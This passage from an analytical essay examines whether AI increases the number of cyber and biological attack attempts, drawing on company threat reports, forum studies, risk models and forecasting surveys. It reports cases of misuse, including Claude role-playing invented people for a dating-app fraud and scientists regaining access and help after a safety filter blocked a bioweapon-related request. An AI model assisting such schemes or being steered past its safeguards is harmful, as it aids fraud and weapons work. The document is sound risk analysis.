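There is some evidence that chatbots have talked people out of suicide. *Loneliness and Suicide Mitigation for Students Using GPT3-Enabled Chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, the app that Chail used. Thirty said, without being prompted, that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. This is relevant to violence because some attackers, including Chail and Livelsberger, also expect or want to die. But these are self-reports, and some students may have been wrong about what stopped them. A similar survey of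 people who had considered killing others would be harder to run, since few would admit it.

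## Whether the number of attempts has risen

If AI is leading more people to attempt attacks, the total number of attempts should eventually rise. Cybercrime is the best place to look first, because hacking and fraud are so common that the number of attempts is very unlikely to double by chance. Attacks with biological and chemical weapons are so rare that their number could double by chance.

### More criminals or busier ones

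A rise in cybercrime wouldn't show that AI had created new criminals, because existing ones may be automating their work and making more attempts each. A single offender can now make thousands. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, who chatted with at least 25,000 users. The studio also used real people, about one for every three AI characters, to make video calls that Claude couldn't. If each deceived user counts as one attempt, this single offender made at least 25,000.

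Few studies compare the number of attacks before and after chatbots became available. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) mentions one that found more abusive internet addresses and more reports of cryptocurrency scams after ChatGPT's release than before it. AI may have contributed to these increases, but so may other changes at the time, such as a change in the number of people who owned cryptocurrency. The totals also don't show whether the extra scams came from new scammers.

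### What account bans show

AI companies can see some offenders directly. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than this and selected the 832 because it had enough detail about what they did, so the figure is not a count of attackers.

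Even a full count of bans could differ from the number of people behind the accounts. Anthropic found one account reselling access to more than a dozen customers, and 16 accounts that belonged to two linked Iranian surveillance units. The number of bans can also rise because more people use chatbots or because the company gets better at catching offenders.

Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* summarises the study of the 832 accounts, which recorded 13,873 actions using 482 techniques. The account holders most often used AI to prepare for attacks. If unskilled hackers can now carry out advanced attacks, that is evidence of efficacy uplift. It would be evidence of volume uplift only if some of them would not otherwise have attacked anyone, which a list of techniques can't show.

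Other companies mostly describe existing attackers becoming more productive. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scammers, hackers and propagandists, and that these networks were adding AI to "old playbooks to move faster". The February 2026 edition similarly describes people combining AI with websites and social media accounts. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police calls, which are all old kinds of fraud.

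Google's account changed more during 2026. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers using AI to become more productive at research, deception and writing malicious software. By May, the group was describing a shift to AI use on an "industrial scale". Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* adds that the company had for the first time caught an attacker with a tool, probably developed with AI, for exploiting a flaw in software that its makers didn't know about. The attacker planned to use the tool widely, but Google may have found it in time to prevent that. One attacker could make thousands of attempts with a tool like that.

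### Who the attackers were

The September 2026 report from Anthropic gives enough detail about several hacking operations to ask whether the people behind them were new to it.

| Who | Scale of the operation | Signs of earlier experience |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations targeted | Linked to a known state hacking group |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Data on about 200 organisations taken through one software company | The group was already known for large thefts |
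| A Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies |
| A Chinese-speaking team including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Both studied computing, and one had interned at a security company |
| A French-speaking political activist | 42 targets, with access gained to at least 14 | Unknown |

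At least three of the five had done this kind of thing before. The students may have been new to hacking foreign governments, but they had relevant training, and one was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

The activist comes closest to being a newcomer. Working alone, they broke into the systems of political parties, media organisations and think tanks, then built a website where anyone could look up people linked to a political movement. Anthropic presents the case as evidence that AI can turn minor activists into serious threats. But someone with strong political views and an interest in hacking might have attacked the same organisations without AI, and broken into fewer of them.

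According to Anthropic, experienced criminals might also attack more often, because AI reduces the labour and skill each attack requires but leaves the potential reward about the same, so more targets become worthwhile. A criminal who has already decided to steal still applies the decision rule p × V > C + A to each target, and more targets satisfy it when C falls.

These operations aren't a representative sample. Anthropic describes them as its most notable cases, so they are unlikely to include a beginner's failed attempt to hack a school.

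### What criminals say to each other

Beginners are easier to find on the open forums where people discuss cybercrime. Hughes and two other British academics searched a Cambridge University collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts for terms related to AI. They found 97,895 relevant discussions that began between November 2022 and December 2025. They analysed 3,203 of these closely, and one of the researchers read more than 20,000 others.

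The researchers use the word "vibercrime" for a possible future in which coding assistants make cybercrime easy enough to draw in many unskilled people. They found little sign of this. Forum members were excited about chatbots sold specially for crime and often asked for free access, but the researchers saw no significant evidence of beginners using them successfully. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was just an unrestricted version of ChatGPT. Experienced programmers found ordinary chatbots useful, mainly for saving time on routine code.

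AI made the most difference in schemes that were already heavily automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. The people running these schemes used AI to produce more material, partly because each page or conversation was earning them less. This is consistent with existing offenders making more attempts.

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 discussions. About 77,000 came from the additional seven months, compared with 98,000 from the previous three years, so criminals were probably talking about AI far more. However, the later search may also have picked up older discussions that the first one missed. From January, forum members adopted Claude for coding on a large scale, as legitimate programmers did. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and people often announced that they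 had finished a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

The study is good evidence that AI hadn't made beginners much more successful, at least on open forums. It is weaker evidence about how many beginners were trying, because someone who complains that AI won't write working code for them is already trying. If AI led these people to try, it increased the number of attempts without making those attempts more likely to succeed.

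However, forum members also complained about falling traffic and an ageing membership, which we would not expect if many newcomers were arriving. Newcomers might be learning from chatbots without ever visiting a forum. Hughes and colleagues doubt this because people join forums for company and status as well as information, but they accept that some of these communities may have moved to apps such as Telegram and Discord. They studied what people wrote, not the crimes they committed, and couldn't see closed groups.

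Cybercrime was already easy to enter before chatbots. Someone with no technical skill could download a ready-made script or pay for an attack as a service, and Hughes and colleagues argue that technical skill now matters little to most of the business. AI therefore had little room to make entry easier. But the science behind biological weapons is still very difficult for most people, so the lack of an obvious wave of new cybercriminals is weak evidence of what would happen if biology looked easier.

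AI could also increase crime by making honest work harder to find. That would lower A, the appeal of the best alternative, and make crime more attractive even if it looked no easier. Members of the forums reported in 2026 that prices for software work were falling and freelance jobs were becoming scarcer, and some were doing low-paid manual work to supplement their income from fraud. But AI is also making some crimes less profitable. Spammers complained that fewer people were clicking through to websites from Google, and romance scammers complained that lonely people were talking to chatbots instead of to them.

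Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers seems to contradict these findings, but the two sources looked at different people. Anthropic picked out the most striking users of its own models, while Hughes and colleagues mostly read posts by small-time fraudsters and hobbyists. AI could be helping a few capable people do far more while doing little for the many who are less capable. There is therefore fairly good evidence that some existing offenders are making more attempts, but poor evidence that AI has created many new offenders.

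### Possible biological weapons efforts

In the same September 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. It knew of no other private company that had published such evidence, so there is no earlier figure to compare with these five.

Everyone involved was a working scientist, and at least four of the five projects had some connection to a state. The first was a grant application for work at a military research institute to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The second concerned how bird flu adapts to mammals. The third was a grant application about the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and the other two involved venoms and toxins. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries.

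Volz reported the story for the New York Times in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. "Blocked" describes the chikungunya case best, because Claude's safety filter stopped the request for help with the application. But the people who had supplied the scientists with access were back within days after Anthropic banned the accounts, and Claude later helped edit documents about the research.

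The other scientists all got some help before Anthropic banned them. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the filters limited this person to older, weaker models, which Anthropic thinks contributed little. Claude drafted the third project's entire grant application in about an hour. The filters hardly affected the work on venoms and toxins, because Anthropic designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

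Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It judged the cases by the kind of research, the institutions involved and the efforts at concealment. One scientist told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in official progress reports. Other signs of concealment are ambiguous, because Claude isn't available in the countries concerned and even a scientist working on a vaccine would have had to hide their location to use it. In a separate check of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, Anthropic found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

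Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company doesn't know whether the research in the chikungunya case "was meant to be weaponised." Two outside experts who read the report before publication were less cautious. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defence, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases supported concerns that bad actors were secretly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

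Weber may be right about the scientists' purpose, but Anthropic's published evidence doesn't establish it. Anthropic points out that scientists can work on a weapons programme without knowing it, as thousands did in the Soviet Union, so even an honest researcher's account might not show what the work was for.

Whatever the scientists intended, they don't look like newcomers. They had training and institutional support, and would probably have been doing similar research without Claude. If any of these projects was a weapons effort, the concern is that AI made it faster or better.

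This evidence mostly leaves out unskilled people who might attempt an attack because a chatbot makes a weapon look manageable. Anthropic regards openly stated malice as a sign that someone isn't very sophisticated, and it chose to report cases in which the requests looked plausibly innocent. An angry beginner would be more likely to ask outright, so the five cases are almost no help in estimating how many such people there are.

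The report's six cases involving conventional weapons have the same limitation. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In the four that involved developing weapons, including a guided rocket and a drone swarm, the people using Claude already had the hardware and expertise.

### How large a rise would have to be

Records of past attempts are too poor to show whether the number has risen. Righetti estimates that most people who try to make a biological weapon give up within three months, and they may leave no trace. If the police find a plot, they may keep the details secret or charge the suspect with something else. Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme is well documented partly because a reporter happened to buy two stolen computers.

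Even counts of actual attacks differ. The Combating Terrorism Center counts 38 biological attacks from 1970 to 2019, well above Batalis's figure for all of history. Expert judgement doesn't resolve the uncertainty either. Righetti notes that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached very different conclusions from similar models.

If the higher count is right and complete, there have been an average of 0.76 biological attacks a year. The table shows how much that rate would have to rise before we could expect to notice. We count an increase as noticeable if there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing at least that many attacks at the old rate.

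| Years of new data | Attacks expected at the old rate | Attacks needed to stand out | Rise needed for an 80% chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 3 | 5.6-fold |
| 3 | 2.3 | 6 | 3.5-fold |
| 5 | 3.8 | 8 | 2.7-fold |
| 10 | 7.6 | 13 | 2.1-fold |

It would therefore take more than ten years to reliably detect a doubling in the number of attempts. Righetti's model assumes that capable AI doubles the share of people who try to make a virus, except among biologists with laboratory PhDs, so if his assumptions are right, the increase would be roughly that large.

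The calculation is optimistic because it treats attacks as independent. Hijackings came in waves as people copied each other's successes. If biological attacks also come in waves, a cluster of them is weaker evidence of a lasting change than the calculation implies.

A rise in attempts is harder to detect than a rise in attacks. Suppose ten people a year try to make a weapon. If we knew about every one of them, we would probably notice within a year if the number rose to 19. If we knew about only one attempt in ten, the number would have to reach about 55 for us to be as likely to notice. Newcomers who give up early would be even harder to detect than other attackers, so AI could lead many of them to try before the records changed.

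Recorded attempts could also rise because a larger share of attempts is discovered. Anthropic says that AI companies can now see activity that governments can't. If AI companies' reports raised the share of attempts discovered from 10% to 20%, the number recorded would double even if the actual number stayed the same.

For weapons, the lack of a visible rise is consistent with AI having had no effect or having doubled or even tripled the number of attempts. AI companies could narrow this range by publishing each year how many users per million openly seek help with a weapon of mass destruction, using the same detection method each time. Known attacks are too few to show a trend, but there would probably be enough of these users to show one, even though many would be curious or joking and few would make a sustained effort.

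## How risk models treat the number of attempts

There have been so few past attacks that anyone estimating the danger has to make an assumption about how many people will try. Published risk models make very different assumptions, and the choice can change the estimate several-fold.

### A fixed number of attempts

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how an AI company could argue that its safeguards keep the risk from a dangerous model acceptably low. The argument depends on an estimate of how much harm the model adds.

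They consider novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts estimate how long these people would keep working, and how their chance of success grows with the time they put in. Together, these estimates give an average success rate per attempt. The added risk is then:

added risk = attempts per year × damage per successful attack × (average success rate with AI − average success rate without AI)

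(The paper's equation for the risk without AI contains a misprint. It uses the success curve for people who have AI with no safeguards. Taken literally, it would mean that a model with safeguards could never add any risk.)

Safeguards lower the risk in this risk model by using up the attacker's time. Paid testers try to get the AI to answer harmful requests, and the company measures how long they take. Suppose a novice would have a 5% chance of success after three months with an unprotected AI. If getting past the safeguards takes an extra month, the novice needs four months to reach the same 5% chance, and some people will have given up by then.

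Clymer and colleagues explicitly assume that the number of attempts per year is the same with and without AI, and that AI affects the risk only by changing how much time success requires. They admit that some of their assumptions are false. They say a company can make all of them conservative by choosing inputs that overstate the risk, but this is harder than it sounds for the number of attempts.

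### What the fixed number leaves out

In the earlier example, AI doubled both the number of attempts (from ten a year) and the success rate (from 2%), which added 0.6 successful attacks a year. If a₀ and s₀ are the number of attempts and the success rate without AI, and a₁ and s₁ are the same figures with AI, we can split the increase into three parts:

a₁s₁ − a₀s₀ = a₀(s₁ − s₀) + (a₁ − a₀)s₀ + (a₁ − a₀)(s₁ − s₀)

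| Part of the increase | Calculation | Added attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better odds for existing attempts | 10 × 2% | 0.2 |
| New attempts at the old odds | 10 × 2% | 0.2 |
| Further gain from giving the new attempts better odds | 10 × 2% | 0.2 |

With ten attempts, Clymer and colleagues' formula gives 0.2, which covers only the better odds for existing attempts. A cautious company might enter 20 attempts to allow for newcomers. The result is then 0.4, which is still too low because the formula treats the newcomers as people who would have tried anyway and counts only the improvement in their odds. The company would have to enter 30 attempts to get the right answer.

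The problem is worse if AI mainly makes attacks look easier. If AI doubles the number of attempts from 10 to 20 a year but leaves the success rate at 2%, the formula gives an added risk of zero, however many attempts the company enters. The true increase is 0.2 successful attacks a year. The company can avoid this error by using separate numbers of attempts with and without AI, but then it has to estimate how many more people would try because of AI.

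When AI has only a small effect on the number of attempts and on their success rate, the interaction between the two effects adds little. If each rises by 10%, successful attacks increase by 21%, and only one percentage point of that comes from the interaction. But if each is multiplied by five, there are 25 times as many successful attacks, and two thirds of the increase comes from the interaction.

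The breakdown assumes that newcomers are as capable as everyone else. If the ten newcomers in the example had only a 1% chance of success with AI, they would add 0.1 attacks a year rather than 0.4.

Treating the number of attempts as fixed can also make safeguards look less useful than they are. A refusal or fear of being reported to the police may stop some people from attempting an attack, but the formula leaves out this benefit of the company's safeguards.

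Clymer and colleagues also simulate what would happen if someone found a method that completely defeated the safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a company that responds within one month is in time. The simulation assumes that the new method doesn't change how often people start attempts. News of it could well attract newcomers, but they would still need time to succeed, so they would probably add more to the eventual risk than to the risk in the first month.

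### Counting attackers and attacks separately

Cybercrime models need to separate new criminals from busier ones. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, do this for nine kinds of cyberattack. The project, led by the AI risk group SaferAI, estimates the damage from each kind as:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × damage per successful attack

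AI can change any of the four factors. Suppose 100 criminal groups each launch 50 attacks a year, for 5,000 in total. If AI leads 20 more groups to start and each group launches 75 attacks, the total rises to 9,000. Volume uplift is then 1.8, the product of a 1.2-fold increase in groups and a 1.5-fold increase in attacks per group.

Besides volume uplift and efficacy uplift, Murray and colleagues describe "target uplift", the ability to attack larger, more valuable and better-defended victims. A criminal who moves from attacking small shops to attacking a bank may do far more damage without making more attempts or succeeding more often.

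Murray and colleagues first used threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then asked how the factors would change if AI could complete particular tasks from Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tests. For one of the nine kinds of attack, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements, and gave estimates again. For the others, they used language models to simulate experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

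In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time raised the expected damage. The estimates were significantly higher still for an AI that could reliably complete every task in both sets of tests. AI has advanced a lot since then, so the higher estimates may now be more relevant. Across the models, no single factor accounted for most of the increase, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

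The result suggests that a model with a fixed number of attempts would miss part of the risk from cybercrime. But the estimates come from judgement, not from counts of criminals, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and how often each attacks, than about probabilities. This is partly because probabilities have an upper limit. If an attack already succeeds 40% of the time, nobody can predict more than a 2.5-fold improvement, but there is no such limit on the number of attacks. The quantities were also harder to estimate. A hacking test measures what an AI can do, so an expert can reasonably infer from it how much more often an attack would work, but it provides almost no information about how many people want to commit crimes.

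The simulated experts estimated probabilities similar to those given by the human experts, but often predicted much smaller increases in quantities. They were also less uncertain, especially about more capable AI. Their agreement with each other is weak evidence, because language models playing different experts may share the same assumptions. If the human experts are closer to the truth, most of the nine risk models underestimate how many more attacks AI would cause.

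### A trying rate that rises with AI

Righetti applies a similar approach to biological weapons, but estimates the share of people who start an attempt in a year (the "trying rate") rather than the number of attackers. The model covers individuals and groups of up to five who make a virus to cause an epidemic, meaning an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti defines an attempt as at least a month of effort.

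The model multiplies six factors:

- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
- the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory
- the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles, such as detection
- the trying rate
- the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Leaving deaths out of the calculation gives the annual chance of an epidemic. Righetti estimates this chance at 0.15% without advanced AI, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%.

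He then imagines an AI that enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus and helps them draw up a satisfactory plan for an attack. The annual chance rises to 1.05%, with a range of 0.15% to about 13%. The models in Active Site's trial fell far short of the AI he imagines.

Part of the sevenfold rise comes from assuming that the trying rate doubles for everyone except biologists with laboratory PhDs. Righetti reasons in a footnote that more people might be willing to try if they knew AI greatly improved their chances. This applies the earlier decision rule with a higher p. But the doubling is a judgement, and no data show that the trying rate would double rather than stay the same or rise tenfold.

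### How often people try now

The trying rate without AI is also very uncertain. Righetti compares several kinds of evidence, all of them indirect.

| Evidence | Attempts per million people per year |
|---|---|
| Recorded efforts to obtain biological agents other than toxins | about 0.01 |
| Plots to assassinate a US president | 0.1 in the main text, 0.0025 in the appendix |
| Number of people with relevant extreme beliefs, and how often such people turn violent | 0.00002 to 0.01 |
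| Survey of experts and forecasters, for science graduates | 0.01 to 100 |
| Righetti's estimate for science graduates | 0.03 (range 0.003 to 0.3) |
| Righetti's estimate for biology PhDs | 0.3 (range 0.03 to 3) |

The first figure comes from a database of 13 such efforts between 1993 and 2024. At least half of the people whose education was known had a degree. Six or seven cases among 21 million science graduates over 30 years works out to about one case per 100 million graduates per year.

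Righetti also guesses that people attempt to cause an epidemic about as often as Americans plot to kill their president. There have been 32 known plots since the Second World War. The main text gives the rate as 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million. But the appendix's assumed average of 175 million American adults gives nearly 14 billion person-years over that period. The rate is therefore about one plot per 400 million person-years, and the main text's figure is more than 30 times too high.

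The appendix combines the evidence into an average of one person in a billion per year, or 0.001 per million, with a range up to 0.02. The model uses 0.03 for science graduates, which is above that range.

Modelers have good reason to assume more attempts than the records show, because the records miss many. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or about one every three years. Some experts told Righetti they thought more than ten people a year in the country intended to use it. If so, the public record understates such intentions about thirtyfold. However, ricin is much easier to make than a virus, and intending to use it doesn't require a month of work.

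Rates of other kinds of violence suggest an upper limit on how often people attempt to cause an epidemic. Each year, about one in 3 million commercial pilots deliberately crashes a passenger plane, and the United States has roughly one mass shooting per 12 million adults. Righetti assumes that attempts to cause an epidemic are at least ten times rarer than either.

Applying Righetti's trying rates to everyone in the model gives about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, rising to 5.2 with AI. That is hard to reconcile with several experts he interviewed, who thought such attempts happen once in a generation. The experts may have been thinking of more serious attempts, since most of the 2.6 would come from people without a science degree, almost all of whom would fail.

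### How much the extra attempts matter

In Righetti's model, people's ability and their willingness to try change at the same time, so the headline result doesn't show how much each contributes. We can separate their effects using his point estimates.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
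| Could make a virus in a laboratory, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Could overcome the practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people per year, without AI | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attempts per million people per year, with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The chance that a release causes an epidemic is 20% throughout. (Righetti's summary tables label the 26% as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the section that derives it treats it as a success rate.)

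The next table is a new calculation, not Righetti's. It also shows what would happen if the rate at which people without biology PhDs attempt attacks rose by more than he assumes.

| Trying rate of people without biology PhDs | Annual risk if ability doesn't change | Annual risk if AI improves ability |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.16% | 0.68% |
| Doubles | 0.20% | 1.1% |
| Rises fivefold | 0.33% | 2.5% |
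| Rises tenfold | 0.53% | 4.7% |

Improving ability alone multiplies the risk by about 4.3, and doubling the rate of attempts alone multiplies it by about 1.3. Together they multiply it by about 7. The results differ slightly from Righetti's 0.15% and 1.05% because he ran simulations over the whole range of each estimate.

Doubling the trying rate on its own raises the risk by only about a quarter, because biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk without AI and their trying rate doesn't change. Once AI has made other people more capable, PhDs account for only about a third of the risk, so doubling the number of attempts by everyone else raises it by about two thirds.

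The risk rises by 0.97 percentage points in total. Of this, 0.52 points come from better odds for existing attempts, 0.04 from new attempts at the old odds, and 0.41 from better odds for the new attempts. So if AI only made a biological attack look easier, the risk in the model would rise slightly. If AI also made success much more likely, a company that ignored the new attempts would miss nearly half of the increase.

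Righetti's simulations show the same interaction with larger changes. The model without advanced AI gives about 2,000 expected deaths a year. Raising only science graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% gives fewer than 10,000, and raising only the rate at which they try to one per million gives fewer than 33,000. Making both changes gives more than 100,000.

These results assume that newcomers are as capable as people with the same education who would have tried anyway. If newcomers were half as likely to succeed, the risk with AI would be about 0.9% rather than 1.1%. The model also leaves out any effect of AI on perseverance, which could raise the risk again.

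The size of the increase depends heavily on how often people would try without AI. If we use the appendix's rate of 0.001 per million for everyone except biology PhDs, AI multiplies the risk by only 2.3, from 0.12% to 0.28%, even with the doubling. If biology PhDs are no more likely to try than other science graduates, AI multiplies the risk by 17, from 0.05% to 0.9%.

Righetti asked six experts and five experienced forecasters to make their own estimates with the model. These reviewers disagreed about whether people with PhDs are more likely to attempt an attack. Four thought technical education made people less likely to become violent extremists, and two argued the opposite.

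The experts also disagreed about the doubling of the trying rate. One considered raising the rate in the AI scenario but decided this was "too speculative", and two others made the same point. Another expected more attempts by every group, with perhaps the largest increase among science graduates. The median expert estimated that AI would raise the annual risk from 0.2% to 0.6%, which is close to the 0.68% in the table for an unchanged trying rate. But this match doesn't show that the experts rejected the doubling, because they also expected AI to make fewer people capable of an attack than Righetti did.

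Leaving the trying rate unchanged is also a guess, though it may seem cautious. It assumes that an elevenfold improvement in science graduates' ability would persuade no more of them to try. That could be true if nearly everyone who wants to cause an epidemic already tries, or if the rest don't notice that their chances have improved. In the two invented populations from earlier, the same rise in confidence led to ten times as many attempts in one and 1.5 times as many in the other.

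### Forecasts of the total risk

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and forecasters in 2025. It asked them for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached various levels of ability. They didn't have to multiply any factors to answer.

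The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

These questions cover total risk, so they let the number of attempts vary. An expert who thinks AI would inspire more people to try an attack can give a higher risk estimate. But the answers don't show how many experts did this, or how much it added to their estimates. The totals also include accidents, such as laboratory leaks, which don't depend on anyone's willingness to attack.

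The survey asked about attempts separately, having respondents estimate what proportion of various groups would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to make a weapon that could cause a deadly epidemic. According to Righetti, the experts' answers imply about one in 10 million non-experts and one in 100,000 specialists, though two people's answers implied one in 1,000, which he finds absurd. The question covered only 2026 and didn't ask how more capable AI would change these proportions, so the answers provide a base rate but no estimate of how much AI would increase the number of attempts.

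A later survey by the institute shows why a total is hard to interpret. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 respondents to imagine a repeat of Active Site's trial in which 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it. The median forecast of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, a little more than double, even though the imagined success rate was five times as high with AI.

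Someone might give this answer because they expect no new attempts and think novices account for a third of the original risk. The risk from novices would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the other 0.2% would stay the same. But someone who expected AI to double the number of attempts by novices would give the same answer if they thought novices accounted for about 15% of the original risk. The risk from novices would rise tenfold, from about 0.04% to 0.4%, and the rest would stay at about 0.26%.

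When respondents learned that AI had made no significant difference in the real trial, the median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The trial didn't measure whether AI would lead more people to try, so anyone who worried mainly about that had little reason to change their mind. But they might have lowered their forecast anyway, because novices without AI had also done worse than most people expected.

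The two surveys also show how much a forecast can depend on which test the question mentions. SecureBio and the earlier survey's team found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test by April 2025. Most respondents had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, their forecast for 2028 should therefore have been 1.5%. But in the later survey, which involved different people and a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, the median forecast after the laboratory results was 0.2%.

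Forecasters could make the role of attempts explicit by also estimating, for each level of AI ability, how many people would spend at least a month trying and what share of them would succeed. Multiplying each forecaster's two estimates and comparing the result with their forecast of deliberate attacks would show whether that forecast allowed for new attempts. The estimates would also show whether experts on biological weapons disagree as widely about quantities as Murray and colleagues' cybersecurity experts did.

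## How far strong barriers offset more attempts

Someone persuaded by a chatbot to attempt an attack still faces the same barriers as everyone else. If those barriers are strong and AI gives attackers no practical help, the number of attempts might rise substantially without many more attacks succeeding.

### The break-even rule

If there are ten times as many attempts, the average chance of success must fall to a tenth to keep the expected number of successful attacks the same. In the earlier example, ten attempts a year with a 2% chance each lead to an average of 0.2 successful attacks a year. With 100 attempts a year, the average chance would have to fall to 0.2% to keep that number the same.

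If AI doesn't change anyone's ability, the average chance of success can fall only because newcomers are less able than the people who would have tried anyway. The original ten still account for 0.2 expected successes, so the total stays level only if the 90 newcomers have no chance at all. Barriers can reduce the effect of extra attempts almost to zero, but they can't eliminate it unless the newcomers make success harder for everyone else.

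People who say that barriers make extra attempts harmless may mean only that successful attacks would remain very rare. That can be true even if the risk rises tenfold, for example from one in a billion to one in 100 million.

### The chance of at least one success

For an attack that could kill millions, a single success would be a disaster, so the chance of at least one matters more than the average number. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all N of them fail is (1 − p)^N. Therefore:

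chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Ten attempts that each have a 2% chance of success give an 18% chance of at least one success, and 100 such attempts give an 87% chance. The increase is less than tenfold because a probability can't exceed 100%. When the risk is small, ten times as many attempts make a success almost ten times as likely. The break-even rule also holds here, since lowering each attempt's chance to 0.2% brings the overall chance for 100 attempts back to 18%.

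A low success rate offers little protection when attempts take almost no money or effort. If a fraudulent message has one chance in 10,000 of fooling its recipient, someone who sends 50,000 messages has a 99% chance of fooling at least one person.

The formula works for years as well as attempts. In an article for NDU Press (2018), Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar who has long warned about nuclear terrorism, points out that if the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack is 10% a year for 50 years, an attack is almost certain. At 1% a year, the chance over 50 years would be 39%. The conclusion depends heavily on the yearly figure, which has to come from outside the formula.

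It also depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose we are 90% sure that amateurs can't carry out a certain attack, but think each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding if they can. The average chance per attempt is 0.1%, so the formula gives a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds. The right answer is about 10%, because all 1,000 attempts fail if the attack is impossible for amateurs.

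### Barriers in series

Suppose attackers must get past ten independent barriers, each of which stops half the people who reach it. One attempt in 1,024 would succeed, so 1,000 attempts would give a 62% chance of at least one success. With twenty such barriers, about one attempt in a million would succeed, and 1,000 attempts would give only about a 0.1% chance of at least one success.

Each extra barrier of this kind offsets a doubling of attempts, so offsetting a tenfold rise takes between three and four. But a long chain is sensitive to small changes. If AI helped people slightly with all twenty barriers, so that 56% got past each one instead of 50%, successful attacks would become about ten times as common even with the same number of attempts.

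The number of barriers matters less than how many people get past each one. Levi (2006) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Prepared Statement of Michael A. Levi* that twenty independent defences, each with only a 10% chance of stopping a nuclear plot, would together stop about 90% of plots (exactly, 88%). About one plot in eight would still get through, compared with one in a million if each defence stopped half.

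| Share who get past each of 20 barriers | Success rate per attempt | Attempts needed for an even chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 6 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 60 |
| 70% | 1 in 1,250 | about 870 |
| 50% | 1 in 1 million | about 730,000 |
| 33% | 1 in 3.5 billion | about 2.4 billion |

A barrier is also weaker if people can try again. Levi thought someone crossing the US border illegally probably had less than a 50% chance of succeeding on the first try, which might be low enough to deter a nuclear smuggler. But border officials were releasing people they had caught, who could then try again. With a 40% chance each time, a person has a 78% chance of getting across within three tries. Levi suggested giving officials portable radiation detectors so that they would not release anyone carrying nuclear material.

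### The dispute over nuclear terrorism

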